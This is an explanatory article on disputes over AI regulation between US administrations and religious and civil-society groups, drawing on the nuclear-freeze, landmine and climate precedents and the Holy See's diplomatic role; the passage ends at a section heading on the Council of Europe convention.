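# Disputes over AI regulation between US administrations and religious and civil-society voices

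## The parties to the dispute and the powers each holds

On 14 September 2026 US President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the idea of artificial intelligence (AI) destroying humanity was a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks later Pope Leo XIV, the first American to lead the Catholic Church, told reporters that the concerns of AI experts were not "fake news" (ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, 2026).

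Popes, bishops, leaders of other faiths and international campaign groups have asked governments to regulate AI. Some of them want a binding treaty, which would create legal duties for the states that ratify it. US administrations have accepted some of these requests and opposed others, most sharply since Trump returned to office in January 2025. In May 2026 Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. An encyclical is a pope's formal teaching letter, which has high authority for Catholics but no legal force for states.

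A pope cannot compel any government to act, but his diplomats can attend many treaty negotiations. A US president can keep the country out of almost any new agreement, but needs the approval of Congress or the Senate to join some of them.

### What the Holy See is in law

Governments conduct diplomacy with the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, rather than with Vatican City, the small territory in Rome whose status Italy settled with the papacy in 1929. In canon law, the Church's own legal code, "Holy See" covers the pope and the Roman Curia, the departments that do the pope's business. Morss (2015), in *The International Legal Status of the Vatican/Holy See Complex*, cites the view of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that the papacy concludes treaties on behalf of the Holy See and not as ruler of the territory. The popes had lost their earlier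 territory to Italian unification by 1870, but they kept exchanging envoys with governments during the 59 years before they gained Vatican City.

The Holy See has diplomatic relations with 184 states, the European Union and the Order of Malta, according to its Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026). The United States established relations only on 10 January 1984, according to the Holy See Mission's *Countries and Multi-lateral Organizations with which the Holy See has Diplomatic Relations*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that American dealings with the Vatican have long caused concern among the country's Protestants.

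Lawyers disagree about the Holy See's legal status. Ryngaert (2012) argues in *The Legal Status of the Holy See* that it is not a state, because its remit is spiritual and worldwide and it can act without a territorial base. Ryngaert considers it a legal person of its own kind, with rights that few other non-state bodies have. Morss, who is more hostile to the Holy See's position, considers the exchange of envoys closer to courtesy than to law, denies that membership of international bodies confers statehood, and sees the Catholic Church as one faith-based movement among many, whose headquarters deserve no privilege. Morss also objects that the Vatican has enjoyed the immunities of a state without accepting the matching obligations. Other critics have made the same complaint in connection with the sexual abuse of minors.

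The objection about other faiths is hard to answer in principle but has made little difference in practice. The UN treats the Holy See as an "Observer State", and governments accept its signature on treaties. They go by this recognition when they decide whom to admit to talks on AI.

### A seat at the United Nations, usually without a vote

The Holy See became a permanent observer at the UN on 6 April 1964. Only the State of Palestine shares its standing there as a non-member state. Under the UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004), the resolution that fixed its present rights, it may:

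- take part in the general debate, and speak on any agenda item in plenary meetings after the member states have spoken;
- reply to other speakers;
- have its texts circulated as official documents without going through a member state;
- co-sponsor a draft resolution, but only one that mentions the Holy See.

The Holy See cannot vote in the UN General Assembly or put forward candidates. Its diplomats can call for an AI treaty on the record every year, but they cannot sponsor the resolution that would open negotiations.

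The Holy See can vote at some UN conferences that write treaties. According to a note by the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, 2004), it belongs to at least one UN specialised agency and therefore has the same rights as member states in any UN conference open to "all States", including the rights to vote and stand for office. On 7 July 2017 it voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was adopted by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. Christiansen (2017), in *In Its First-ever U.N. Vote, the Holy See Says ‘No’*, attributed its right to vote there to a procedural vote the conference had held a few weeks earlier. The two sources do not fully agree, because the Secretary-General's note implies a standing right. It is safer to conclude that the Holy See's vote depends on how governments set up each conference.

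The Holy See could join an AI treaty, as it has joined the Geneva Conventions, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on the first day it could, 20 September 2017, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Signing and ratification by the Holy See* (2017). Since the Holy See has no AI industry to restrain, its accession to an AI treaty would matter mainly as an example to others.

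### Who speaks for whom

The weight of a Catholic statement depends on who issued it, though news reports often use "the pope", "the Vatican" and "the Church" interchangeably. A pope's own teaching ranks above any other statement from Rome. The Secretariat of State, under Cardinal Pietro Parolin, runs the Holy See's diplomacy, and its envoys present the Holy See's positions at the UN. Other departments, known as dicasteries, publish guidance on doctrine, culture or social questions. The pontifical academies are made up of scholars who give advice, and their papers are not diplomatic positions.

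A national bishops' conference is an assembly of one country's bishops. The one that matters most in these disputes is the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, which lobbies Congress and federal agencies about American law. It has no seat at the UN and does not negotiate for the pope.

No other religion has an equivalent of the Holy See. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation is also a UN observer, but it is an association of governments, not a religious authority. The World Council of Churches, a Geneva-based fellowship of mostly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, works at the UN as a non-governmental organisation. Non-governmental organisations need accreditation, speak when the rules or the chair allow it, and need a friendly government to put forward their proposals.

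The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, both Trump supporters, wrote to the president about AI in 2025. Jewish and Muslim leaders have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that a Vatican academy launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM.

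The secular campaigners have narrower aims. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, focuses on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants rules on autonomous weapons. Unlike the other two, it has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions and observer status at the UN, though no vote.

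Company executives are divided. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Sam Altman of its rival OpenAI were asking for more government oversight, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive, ABC News reported.

The Holy See takes up a large share of the documentary record, partly because its UN seat gives it regular occasions to state a position and a way to put it into official documents. Unlike Protestants, Muslims and Jews, it also has a single leader who can speak for the institution. Pope Leo's nationality and early interest in AI have drawn further attention. Within days of his election in May 2025, he named AI as one of the biggest challenges to humanity. The quantity of Vatican material is a poor guide to how many believers agree with it, or to religious opinion at large.

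### What a US president can do alone

An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office, and he issued a fuller one in June 2026, according to ABC News. An executive order cannot appropriate money or, by itself, override state laws on AI. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, ordinarily requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one.

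Export controls are a stronger tool. Congress has given the executive branch wide authority, chiefly in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to decide which goods, software and technical data may go abroad. An administration that publicly opposes regulation can evidently also exert heavy control over a particular company. ABC News reported that by September 2026 the Trump administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

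The president has more freedom in negotiating than in any other part of foreign affairs. The Supreme Court has held that the president alone has the power to negotiate treaties, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains. The White House therefore decides whether to send a delegation to a conference on AI, which words the delegation tries to remove from the text, and whether it finally objects.

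The president also decides whether to sign a political declaration, a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duties. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviewed the legal grounds that the State Department has published for non-binding instruments since 2023. In every case, including a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, the department relied on the president's constitutional authority alone. Non-binding instruments do not need Congress's approval, but since 2022 the law has required the department to send Congress the texts of significant ones, except those that rest on military or intelligence authorities.

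The law is less clear on leaving an agreement than on declining to join one. On 7 January 2026 the administration withdrew the United States from more than 60 agreements and organisations, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, place the move in a "legal gray zone". Congress has tried to settle the matter for NATO with a 2023 law, examined in the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), that forbids a president to leave the alliance without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress. Supporters of an AI treaty would face the same uncertainty, because a later president might withdraw the United States after an earlier one had joined.

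### Kinds of agreement, and how one state can stop a text

In international law, a "treaty" is any agreement between states, or other entities with international personality, that they intend to have legal effect (Kirgis, 1997, *International Agreements and U.S. Law*). American lawyers usually reserve the word for agreements that need approval by a two-thirds majority of the Senate. A religious leader who asks for a "binding treaty" on AI is using the broader international sense, so the United States could in principle join by any of the first four routes below.

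| Form in US practice | Legally binding between states? | Who must agree on the US side | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes | The president and two thirds of the Senate | The North Atlantic Treaty |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Yes | The president and a majority in both houses of Congress | The North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Executive agreement under an earlier treaty | Yes | The president, within what the Senate has already approved | Jurisdiction over US forces in Japan |
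| Sole executive agreement | Yes | The president | The 1973 Vietnam peace agreement |
| Non-binding instrument, including a political declaration | No | The president | The understanding on military AI |

More than 90% of binding US international agreements are executive agreements, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change that way. The two-thirds rule therefore constrains presidents less than it first appears to. But the courts have never said which subjects must go to the Senate, and an ambitious AI agreement made without Senate approval would invite a legal challenge.

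Some treaties are "self-executing", meaning courts can apply them directly, with the rank of a federal statute and above state law. Many are not, and Congress must pass legislation to give them domestic effect. A promise to inspect AI companies, for instance, would probably need a statute unless existing law already allowed it.

The president appears in every row of the table. The Senate can refuse consent to a treaty or attach conditions that the president must accept before ratifying it, but Congress cannot conclude an AI treaty over the president's objection.

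The effect of an American refusal on other countries depends on the meeting's rules. Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participating state objects, so one government can block it. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates cross-border sales of conventional weapons, was negotiated under this rule. In March 2013, after two weeks of talks in New York, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text, according to the United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty*. More than 90 countries, including the United States, then moved it to the General Assembly, according to Kimball's *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly*. No state has a veto there. On 2 April the treaty passed by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, DW reported in *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013).

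The three governments lost their veto, but the treaty does not bind them, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and none of the three has. The United States has not joined either. The Obama administration signed the treaty in September 2013, but the Senate never voted on it, and Trump disowned the signature in 2019. Governments that want an AI treaty could bypass an American objection in the same way. Their treaty would place no duties on the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based, but it could still govern what those companies do in the countries that joined.

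## Earlier disputes over nuclear weapons, landmines and climate

Religious leaders and campaign groups pressed the US government over other dangers long before they turned to AI. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops condemned much of US nuclear strategy. In 1997 governments and campaigners agreed on a ban on anti-personnel mines without the United States. In 2015 Pope Francis published an encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, six months before the Paris climate conference. Cuts in nuclear arsenals, a mine ban and a climate agreement followed, but it is hard to tell how far moral pressure caused them.

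### The bishops' letter on nuclear weapons

In November 1980 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, the forerunner of today's US bishops' conference, authorised a committee to draft a pastoral letter on war and peace, chaired by Joseph Bernardin, soon to be Archbishop of Chicago. According to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*, the committee heard 36 witnesses, including Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's defence secretary. By November 1982 its draft called for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying new weapons. The committee also rejected any first use of nuclear weapons, an option NATO kept open because the Soviet bloc had larger conventional forces in Europe. The Reagan administration opposed both positions. Time reported that its officials feared the letter would encourage the peace movement and build pressure for the West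 to disarm alone.

After news of the bishops' first draft leaked in June 1982, National Security Adviser William Clark, himself a Catholic, asked other Catholics to press the administration's views on the bishops. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* holds a staff memo of 29 July and a draft letter from Clark to Clare Boothe Luce, who sat on the board of a Catholic peace centre. Clark's staff objected that the bishops had left out American arms-control proposals, such as a one-third cut in ballistic missile warheads, and had misunderstood US strategy, which the staff said did not target Soviet civilians "as such". Apart from first use, the staff wrote, the bishops' position was "remarkably consistent with current U.S. policy". "Active measures" was a term for covert Soviet influence operations, so the folder's label hints at suspicion of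 the bishops, but neither the memo nor the letter accuses them of serving Moscow.

As part of the lobbying, State Department envoy Vernon Walters briefed Pope John Paul II in Rome on US nuclear strategy in October 1982. In November, Clark sent the bishops a seven-page letter while they were meeting in Washington, according to Christianity Today's *Bishops Debate Bomb*. Time judged that the campaign had not changed the minds of the bishops or the pope.

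That verdict was slightly premature, because the committee made some concessions in its third draft, in the spring of 1983. The draft gave more credit to US disarmament efforts and criticised the Soviets more, changes that Time's *Roman Catholic leaders again criticize U.S. nuclear arms policy* called "minor concessions". It also changed "halt" to "curb" in the passage on new nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *US welcomes a change in bishops' A-arms letter* reported that the State Department welcomed the draft as a far better account of US policy. At their final meeting in Chicago in May, the bishops restored "halt" and adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms* credited Reagan's officials with two lasting revisions, an explicit recognition of their interest in arms control and a statement that they opposed targeting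 civilian populations.

Pressure from inside the Church may have had more effect. In January 1983 the American drafters met European bishops at the Vatican, and John Paul asked the Americans to separate official teaching from its practical application. The final text clearly separated the two, so a Catholic could accept the prohibition on killing civilians and still dispute the American bishops' judgement about a nuclear freeze.

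The National Conference of Catholic Bishops was less accommodating than Clark had hoped on the targeting of civilians. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) quoted his assurance on the subject in a footnote but argued that it did not settle the matter. The bishops had learned that the US war plan listed 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone. Administration officials had also agreed in talks with the bishops' committee that a large exchange confined to military targets would kill almost as many people as a direct attack on cities. The bishops therefore gave nuclear deterrence only a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", as a stage on the way to disarmament.

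There is little sign that any of this changed government policy. The United States began to deploy new missiles in Western Europe that November, and neither it nor NATO has ever renounced first use. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their land-based intermediate-range missiles, but the agreement grew out of Reagan's own offer, which Clark's staff had described in the letter to Luce nine months before the bishops voted. A freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place. In 1989 the theologian David Hollenbach, who had defended the bishops' letter, found it "already dated" because of the changes under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Crisis Magazine's *Ten Years After*. The Catholic writer George Weigel was harsher. He argued in Denver Catholic that Reagan had understood better than many churchmen that the West could win the Cold War and not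 merely manage it.

The bishops may still have had some indirect influence. They lent respectability to the wider peace movement, and historians disagree about how far that movement pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Clark and Weinberger would hardly have spent months on the letter if they had thought it harmless, though their worry was its effect on public opinion.

### How the landmine negotiators went around the consensus rule

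Campaigners against anti-personnel mines first lobbied the governments revising the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Opponents of a ban, including India and China, used that rule to weaken the new text until it imposed almost no effective limits, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank. The review ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 to "widespread dismay", Maslen and Herby (1998) recalled in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. After the review, both helped to negotiate the ban for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

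Canada then invited only willing states to a conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and fifty took part, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference*. At the closing session the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had no UN mandate but did not need one, since states may conclude treaties outside the UN. Austria supplied a draft, and representatives of 111 countries discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. Other meetings, many organised by the campaigners, built political support. Human Rights Watch (2011), one of the groups behind the campaign, recalled "a relentless momentum". The final negotiation took place in Oslo in September 1997.

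President Bill Clinton's administration officially shared the campaigners' aim. In an interview for ADST, an oral-history archive of the US foreign service, an American diplomat recalled telling a British colleague in 1993 that Washington would call for the "eventual elimination" of landmines. The colleague dismissed the idea as a gimmick. Britain later became one of the treaty's strongest backers. Peace Magazine reported that the United States spent months pressing to move the talks to the UN Conference on Disarmament, another body that works by consensus, and joined the Ottawa group only at the last minute.

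American negotiators at Oslo made their support conditional on an exception for Korea, where mines helped defend the South against the North, and a delay of several years before the main obligations took effect. African states, about a third of the participants, insisted on an immediate ban without exceptions, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Some of them were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. The conference's South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, complained that CNN covered the talks as if the world had only one capital. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote to adopt the text, so the United States could not block it, and it could offer the majority nothing they wanted more than a ban without exceptions or delay. Governments began signing the treaty on 3 December 1997, but the United States did not join and sent a delegation as observers.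 The Holy See signed that month and ratified early in 1998.

The treaty's effect on American practice is uncertain, partly because that practice had begun to change before the treaty existed. Congress stopped exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992. In the treaty's first 25 years, US forces hardly used the mines, and the United States became the largest funder of mine clearance. In 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula, which brought American policy close to the treaty's terms although the United States had no legal duty to follow them. This record fits the campaigners' argument that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even for countries that have not joined it, but it also fits the simpler explanation that American forces needed mines less than before.

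Limits set only by policy are easy to reverse. Trump lifted Obama's limits on anti-personnel mines in 2020. Biden restored them in 2022 but approved a transfer of the mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Countries can also leave the Mine Ban Treaty, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

### *Laudato Si'* and the Paris Agreement

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'* on 18 June 2015. In September he spent five days in the United States, where he met Obama and addressed Congress and the UN General Assembly. In December governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

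The American position was largely fixed before the encyclical appeared. Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, had announced their emissions goals together in November 2014, and the United States had sent its formal target to the UN in March 2015. Francis was encouraging a president who already wanted a deal. At Paris the American negotiators worried more about the Senate, which would probably have refused consent to binding emissions targets. They insisted that each country set its own targets and have no legal duty to meet them. On the last day they had "shall" replaced with "should" in a clause on the targets of developed countries, which allowed Obama to join by executive agreement. The Holy See attended as an observer and joined the agreement only in 2022.

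If Francis made a difference in the United States, it was probably through public opinion. Several groups of researchers measured this and reached conclusions that look incompatible.

A team from Yale and George Mason universities questioned the same 905 people, 222 of them Catholics, in the spring of 2015 and again in October. Of the Catholics, 35% said the pope had influenced their views on global warming, Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, reported. Most of these chose "a little", and only 6% of all the Catholics chose "a lot". The share of Catholics who were certain that warming was happening rose 13 points to 44%, compared with a 6-point rise to 40% among all respondents. The researchers called this "the Francis Effect". The share of Catholics who blamed human activity for warming barely changed, falling one point to 56%.

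Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* credited one speech with shifting opinion by 10 to 20 points, but its panel had no comparison group, so it could not separate the speech's effect from the effects of other events in those months. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* also found some papal influence, but named severe droughts as another reason for rising belief in global warming.

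The team surveyed a separate sample of 1,330 adults in the same weeks of October, and the pope's influence looked smaller. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2015) reported that 20% of Catholics and 5% of other Americans said his position had influenced their own views. Part of the gap between the first survey's 35% and this 20% may come from differences in how the two surveys let people report a slight influence. Only 4% of the second sample said they had changed their opinion about global warming at all in the past year.

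Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, found that the pope's encyclical had no broad effect on concern about climate change. American Catholics were already divided by party before the encyclical, when 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were causing climate change. The study used 2,755 telephone interviews and oversampled Catholics. Half the interviews took place just before the encyclical's release and half in the two weeks after it. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who had not. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also considered the pope less credible on climate change than those who did not.

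Li and colleagues explained this as a response to cross-pressure. Conservative Catholics who learned that the pope disagreed with Republican politicians had to discount one or the other, and many discounted the pope. Some prominent Catholic Republicans had already set an example. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said he did not get economic policy from his pope, and the former senator Rick Santorum wanted the Church to leave science to scientists. The bishops had met the same objection in 1982, when critics told them nuclear strategy was beyond their competence.

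Li and colleagues wrote that the encyclical "backfired" with conservatives, which is a strong word for their evidence. The effects were small, with standardised coefficients of about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship. They acknowledged that the causation may run the other way, because people with firm views on climate follow the news about it and were therefore more likely to hear of the encyclical. To check, they looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after its release. The 175 who learned of it between the interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change. The evidence for the pattern in the pope's credibility was stronger, though conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to rate him as less credible.

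An experiment avoids the problem of who hears the news by assigning the message at random. In May 2016 Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues showed a photograph of Francis to half of a sample of 1,212 American adults, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict*. People who saw it were more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, especially Republicans. Democrats who saw it felt more personally responsible for climate change. The effects were stronger in people who knew more about the pope's views, which suggests that the photograph reminded them of something they had already heard. About 44% of the sample knew nothing of those views. The experiment is the best evidence that Francis could change beliefs, but it measured only the immediate reaction, not how long it lasted.

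### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their timing and the questions they asked. Li and colleagues finished their interviews two weeks after the encyclical, when conservative commentators were attacking it. The Yale and George Mason team surveyed its panel again in October, after a papal visit that drew wide and friendlier coverage. Li and colleagues suggested that opinion may have shifted as the news became less contentious.

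The researchers also measured different beliefs. Li and colleagues combined questions on whether humans cause climate change, how serious it is and what most scientists think, while Schuldt's team asked about morality and responsibility. A Republican who has just seen the pope's picture may well agree that climate change is a moral issue and still doubt that humans are causing it. Average concern can also rise across the whole population while falling among conservatives, if it rises enough among everyone else.

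The studies make it likely that Francis led some Americans to think of climate change in moral terms, but unlikely that he persuaded many doubters about its cause. *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical* (2015) found that fewer than two in five churchgoing Catholics heard about the encyclical from their priest in the first month. A later analysis, described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), found that people who had heard of the encyclical accepted or rejected its claims according to how credible they found Francis, which depended heavily on their politics. It is unknown whether the gains lasted. YouGov found a similar rise after the encyclical, but noted that an earlier rise, after a report by two US government science agencies, had soon faded.

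### Conditions for success

The three disputes ended differently, and some of the reasons are relevant to any campaign for an international agreement on AI, though three cases cannot establish a rule.

The attitude of the administration mattered more than the strength of the moral case. Francis found Obama already committed to a climate agreement, while the bishops spent two and a half years on a letter that Reagan's officials were determined to contest. Even a sympathetic president could refuse a key demand, as Clinton did in the landmine talks when he endorsed the goal of a ban but would not give up the mines in Korea. New presidents could also reverse earlier commitments. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in his first term, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to power.

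Having a text that governments could negotiate and sign also helped. Austria's draft let the Ottawa group start work within months of the failure in Geneva, before enthusiasm faded or opponents organised. The American bishops had recommendations but no draft treaty, and no place in the talks between Washington and Moscow to present one.

The landmine campaigners could also get around a veto, which may be the hardest condition to reproduce. A mine ban does some good even if large powers stay out, because every country that joins stops laying mines that would maim its own people. Obama's climate negotiators could not get around objections at home so easily, and they accepted weaker obligations to secure American participation. The nuclear freeze campaigners had no way around a veto, because an agreement without the United States or the Soviet Union would have frozen almost nothing. Frontier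 models, the most capable AI systems of their time, come from companies in very few countries, so a treaty on them looks more like the nuclear case. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which many armies could build or buy, would be closer to the mine ban.

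## Calls for an AI treaty under Pope Francis and President Biden, 2020–2024

The Vatican's first large initiative on AI, in 2020, was a set of ethical principles for companies, governments and universities to sign. Pope Francis first called for binding law in December 2023. By then President Joe Biden's administration was building its AI policy from an executive order and summit declarations, and it soon added a UN resolution. Francis and Biden worried about many of the same harms and both wanted AI to respect human rights, but they differed over whether international law should bind the companies that develop it.

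### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics, launched the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. According to Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the first signatories were the academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice-president of IBM; the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Italy's innovation minister.

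The Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) contains six principles:

- transparency: AI systems must be explainable;
- inclusion: they must take everyone's needs into account;
- responsibility: the people who design and deploy them must act responsibly and openly;
- impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it;
- reliability: they must work dependably;
- security and privacy: they must be secure and respect users' privacy.

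The signatories also endorsed some regulation. They called legal rules indispensable "in some cases", suggested a "duty of explanation" for automated decisions, and wanted new rules for technologies that threaten human rights, such as facial recognition. But they created no body to check whether companies follow the principles and no penalty for companies that break them. In the original text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" on the ethical use of AI. In the firmer wording on the Rome Call website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles.

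When the Rome Call launched, Fortune (2020) predicted that critics would find it vague and hard to enforce, and noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. The article also reported that Microsoft and IBM belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that some critics accused of using its influence to weaken government regulation. Signing the Rome Call did not prevent a company from lobbying against laws that would make the same principles binding.

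The Vatican had more success in attracting other religions. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call in January 2023. Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh, Shinto and other leaders signed on 10 July 2024 in the Peace Memorial Park in Hiroshima, a city that an American atomic bomb had destroyed in 1945. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) named Cisco, Microsoft and IBM among the companies taking part. The event brought sixteen new signatories, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The organisers reasoned that because 85% of the world's people identify with a religious tradition, and leaders of all the major religions had signed, the Rome Call was now "representative of most people on the planet". This overstates its support, since nobody had asked those people and few of the religions have a leader who can commit the other members.

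### Francis's message and his G7 speech

On 8 December 2023, Pope Francis signed *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the Church's World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. In it, he urged governments to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms" (Francis, 2023). He argued that because AI crosses borders, countries need international agreements as well as national regulation, and that international organisations can help to apply and enforce those agreements. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a say in the debate about it.

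Most of the harms Francis listed were familiar from existing software. An algorithm might help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, and repeat the prejudices in its data across thousands of cases. Governments might use AI for mass surveillance, and others might use it to interfere in elections. Francis also wrote that it was not enough to presume that AI's designers would act ethically, and that public bodies had to examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected. This position is in tension with the Rome Call, which depends on its signatories' good faith, although Francis evidently saw the two as complementary and kept praising the Rome Call.

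The proposal was very broad. Francis did not suggest a forum for negotiations, a list of prohibited uses or a way to inspect companies. No government drafted a text for it the way Austria had for the landmine ban.

On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. The Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) listed a meeting with Biden among his appointments that day. He told the leaders that a machine can choose between options by applying criteria or statistics, but that only a person can decide, because a decision involves weighing values. His example was software that helps judges decide on home confinement by predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. The software may treat ethnic origin or an old parking fine as evidence, and it cannot take into account that people may change.

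An American president could have agreed with nearly all of the speech apart from its one demand for a prohibition. Francis asked governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", adding, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He recommended the Rome Call rather than repeating his request for a general AI treaty, arguing that people who cannot agree on a single set of values can still share principles. He left it to "healthy politics" to create the conditions for using AI well.

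### The Biden administration's approach

Biden had signed his main AI policy, the executive order of 30 October 2023, less than six weeks before Francis signed the peace message. The order required companies training the largest models, above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. It also told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing and public benefits, a concern Francis shared. The reporting rule was binding, but it required companies only to disclose their work, not to stop it. Because the order rested on the president's existing powers, the next administration was able to revoke it, and did.

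Abroad, the administration worked mainly through non-binding texts. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union (EU) agreed on a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on research and testing but accepted no legal duties. Vice-President Kamala Harris argued in London that week that governments should also treat present harms, such as someone losing their health cover because of a faulty algorithm, as safety issues.

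The United States then drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution asked governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the title of Biden's order, and not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Like most Assembly resolutions, it was only a recommendation, and it did not cover military uses. On autonomous weapons, too, the administration preferred voluntary commitments, while Francis wanted a ban.

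Biden's officials spent two years helping to write a treaty on AI, so they did not oppose all binding law on the technology.

### How companies came to be optional in the first AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It opened negotiations on an AI treaty in 2022 and admitted eleven non-European observers, including the United States and the Holy See. According to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, the American delegation had no vote but was one of the two most influential parties, along with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) found in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the Biden administration wanted a binding agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI, partly as a tool in its rivalry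 with China.

The same officials resisted binding rules for private companies. By early 2024, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom were threatening not to sign the treaty if it covered private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, by the American law firm Akin. They proposed that the treaty cover a country's companies only if its government opted in, while the EU proposed covering companies by default and letting governments opt out.

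Groups lobbied on both sides of whether the treaty should bind private companies. On 24 January 2024 SIIA (2024), an American software trade association, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty. It warned against handing US regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" while Congress was still debating its own rules. More than fifty organisations, mostly digital-rights and press-freedom groups, signed ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*. They argued that because companies make most AI systems and operate many of them, a treaty that excluded companies would give those companies "a blank check". They also rejected a blanket exemption for national security.

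The American position had a practical basis. Hoxtell explains that Congress had not passed a general AI law, and that Biden's negotiators could work only within existing law and did not want to get ahead of Congress. The effect on the treaty was still much the same as if they had objected on principle.

European governments could give way without losing much, because the EU's own AI Act would soon bind companies operating there whatever the treaty contained. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many member states preferred a weaker text with more signatories. In the landmine negotiations at Oslo in 1997, the majority had chosen a stronger text with fewer signatories.

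### What the convention requires

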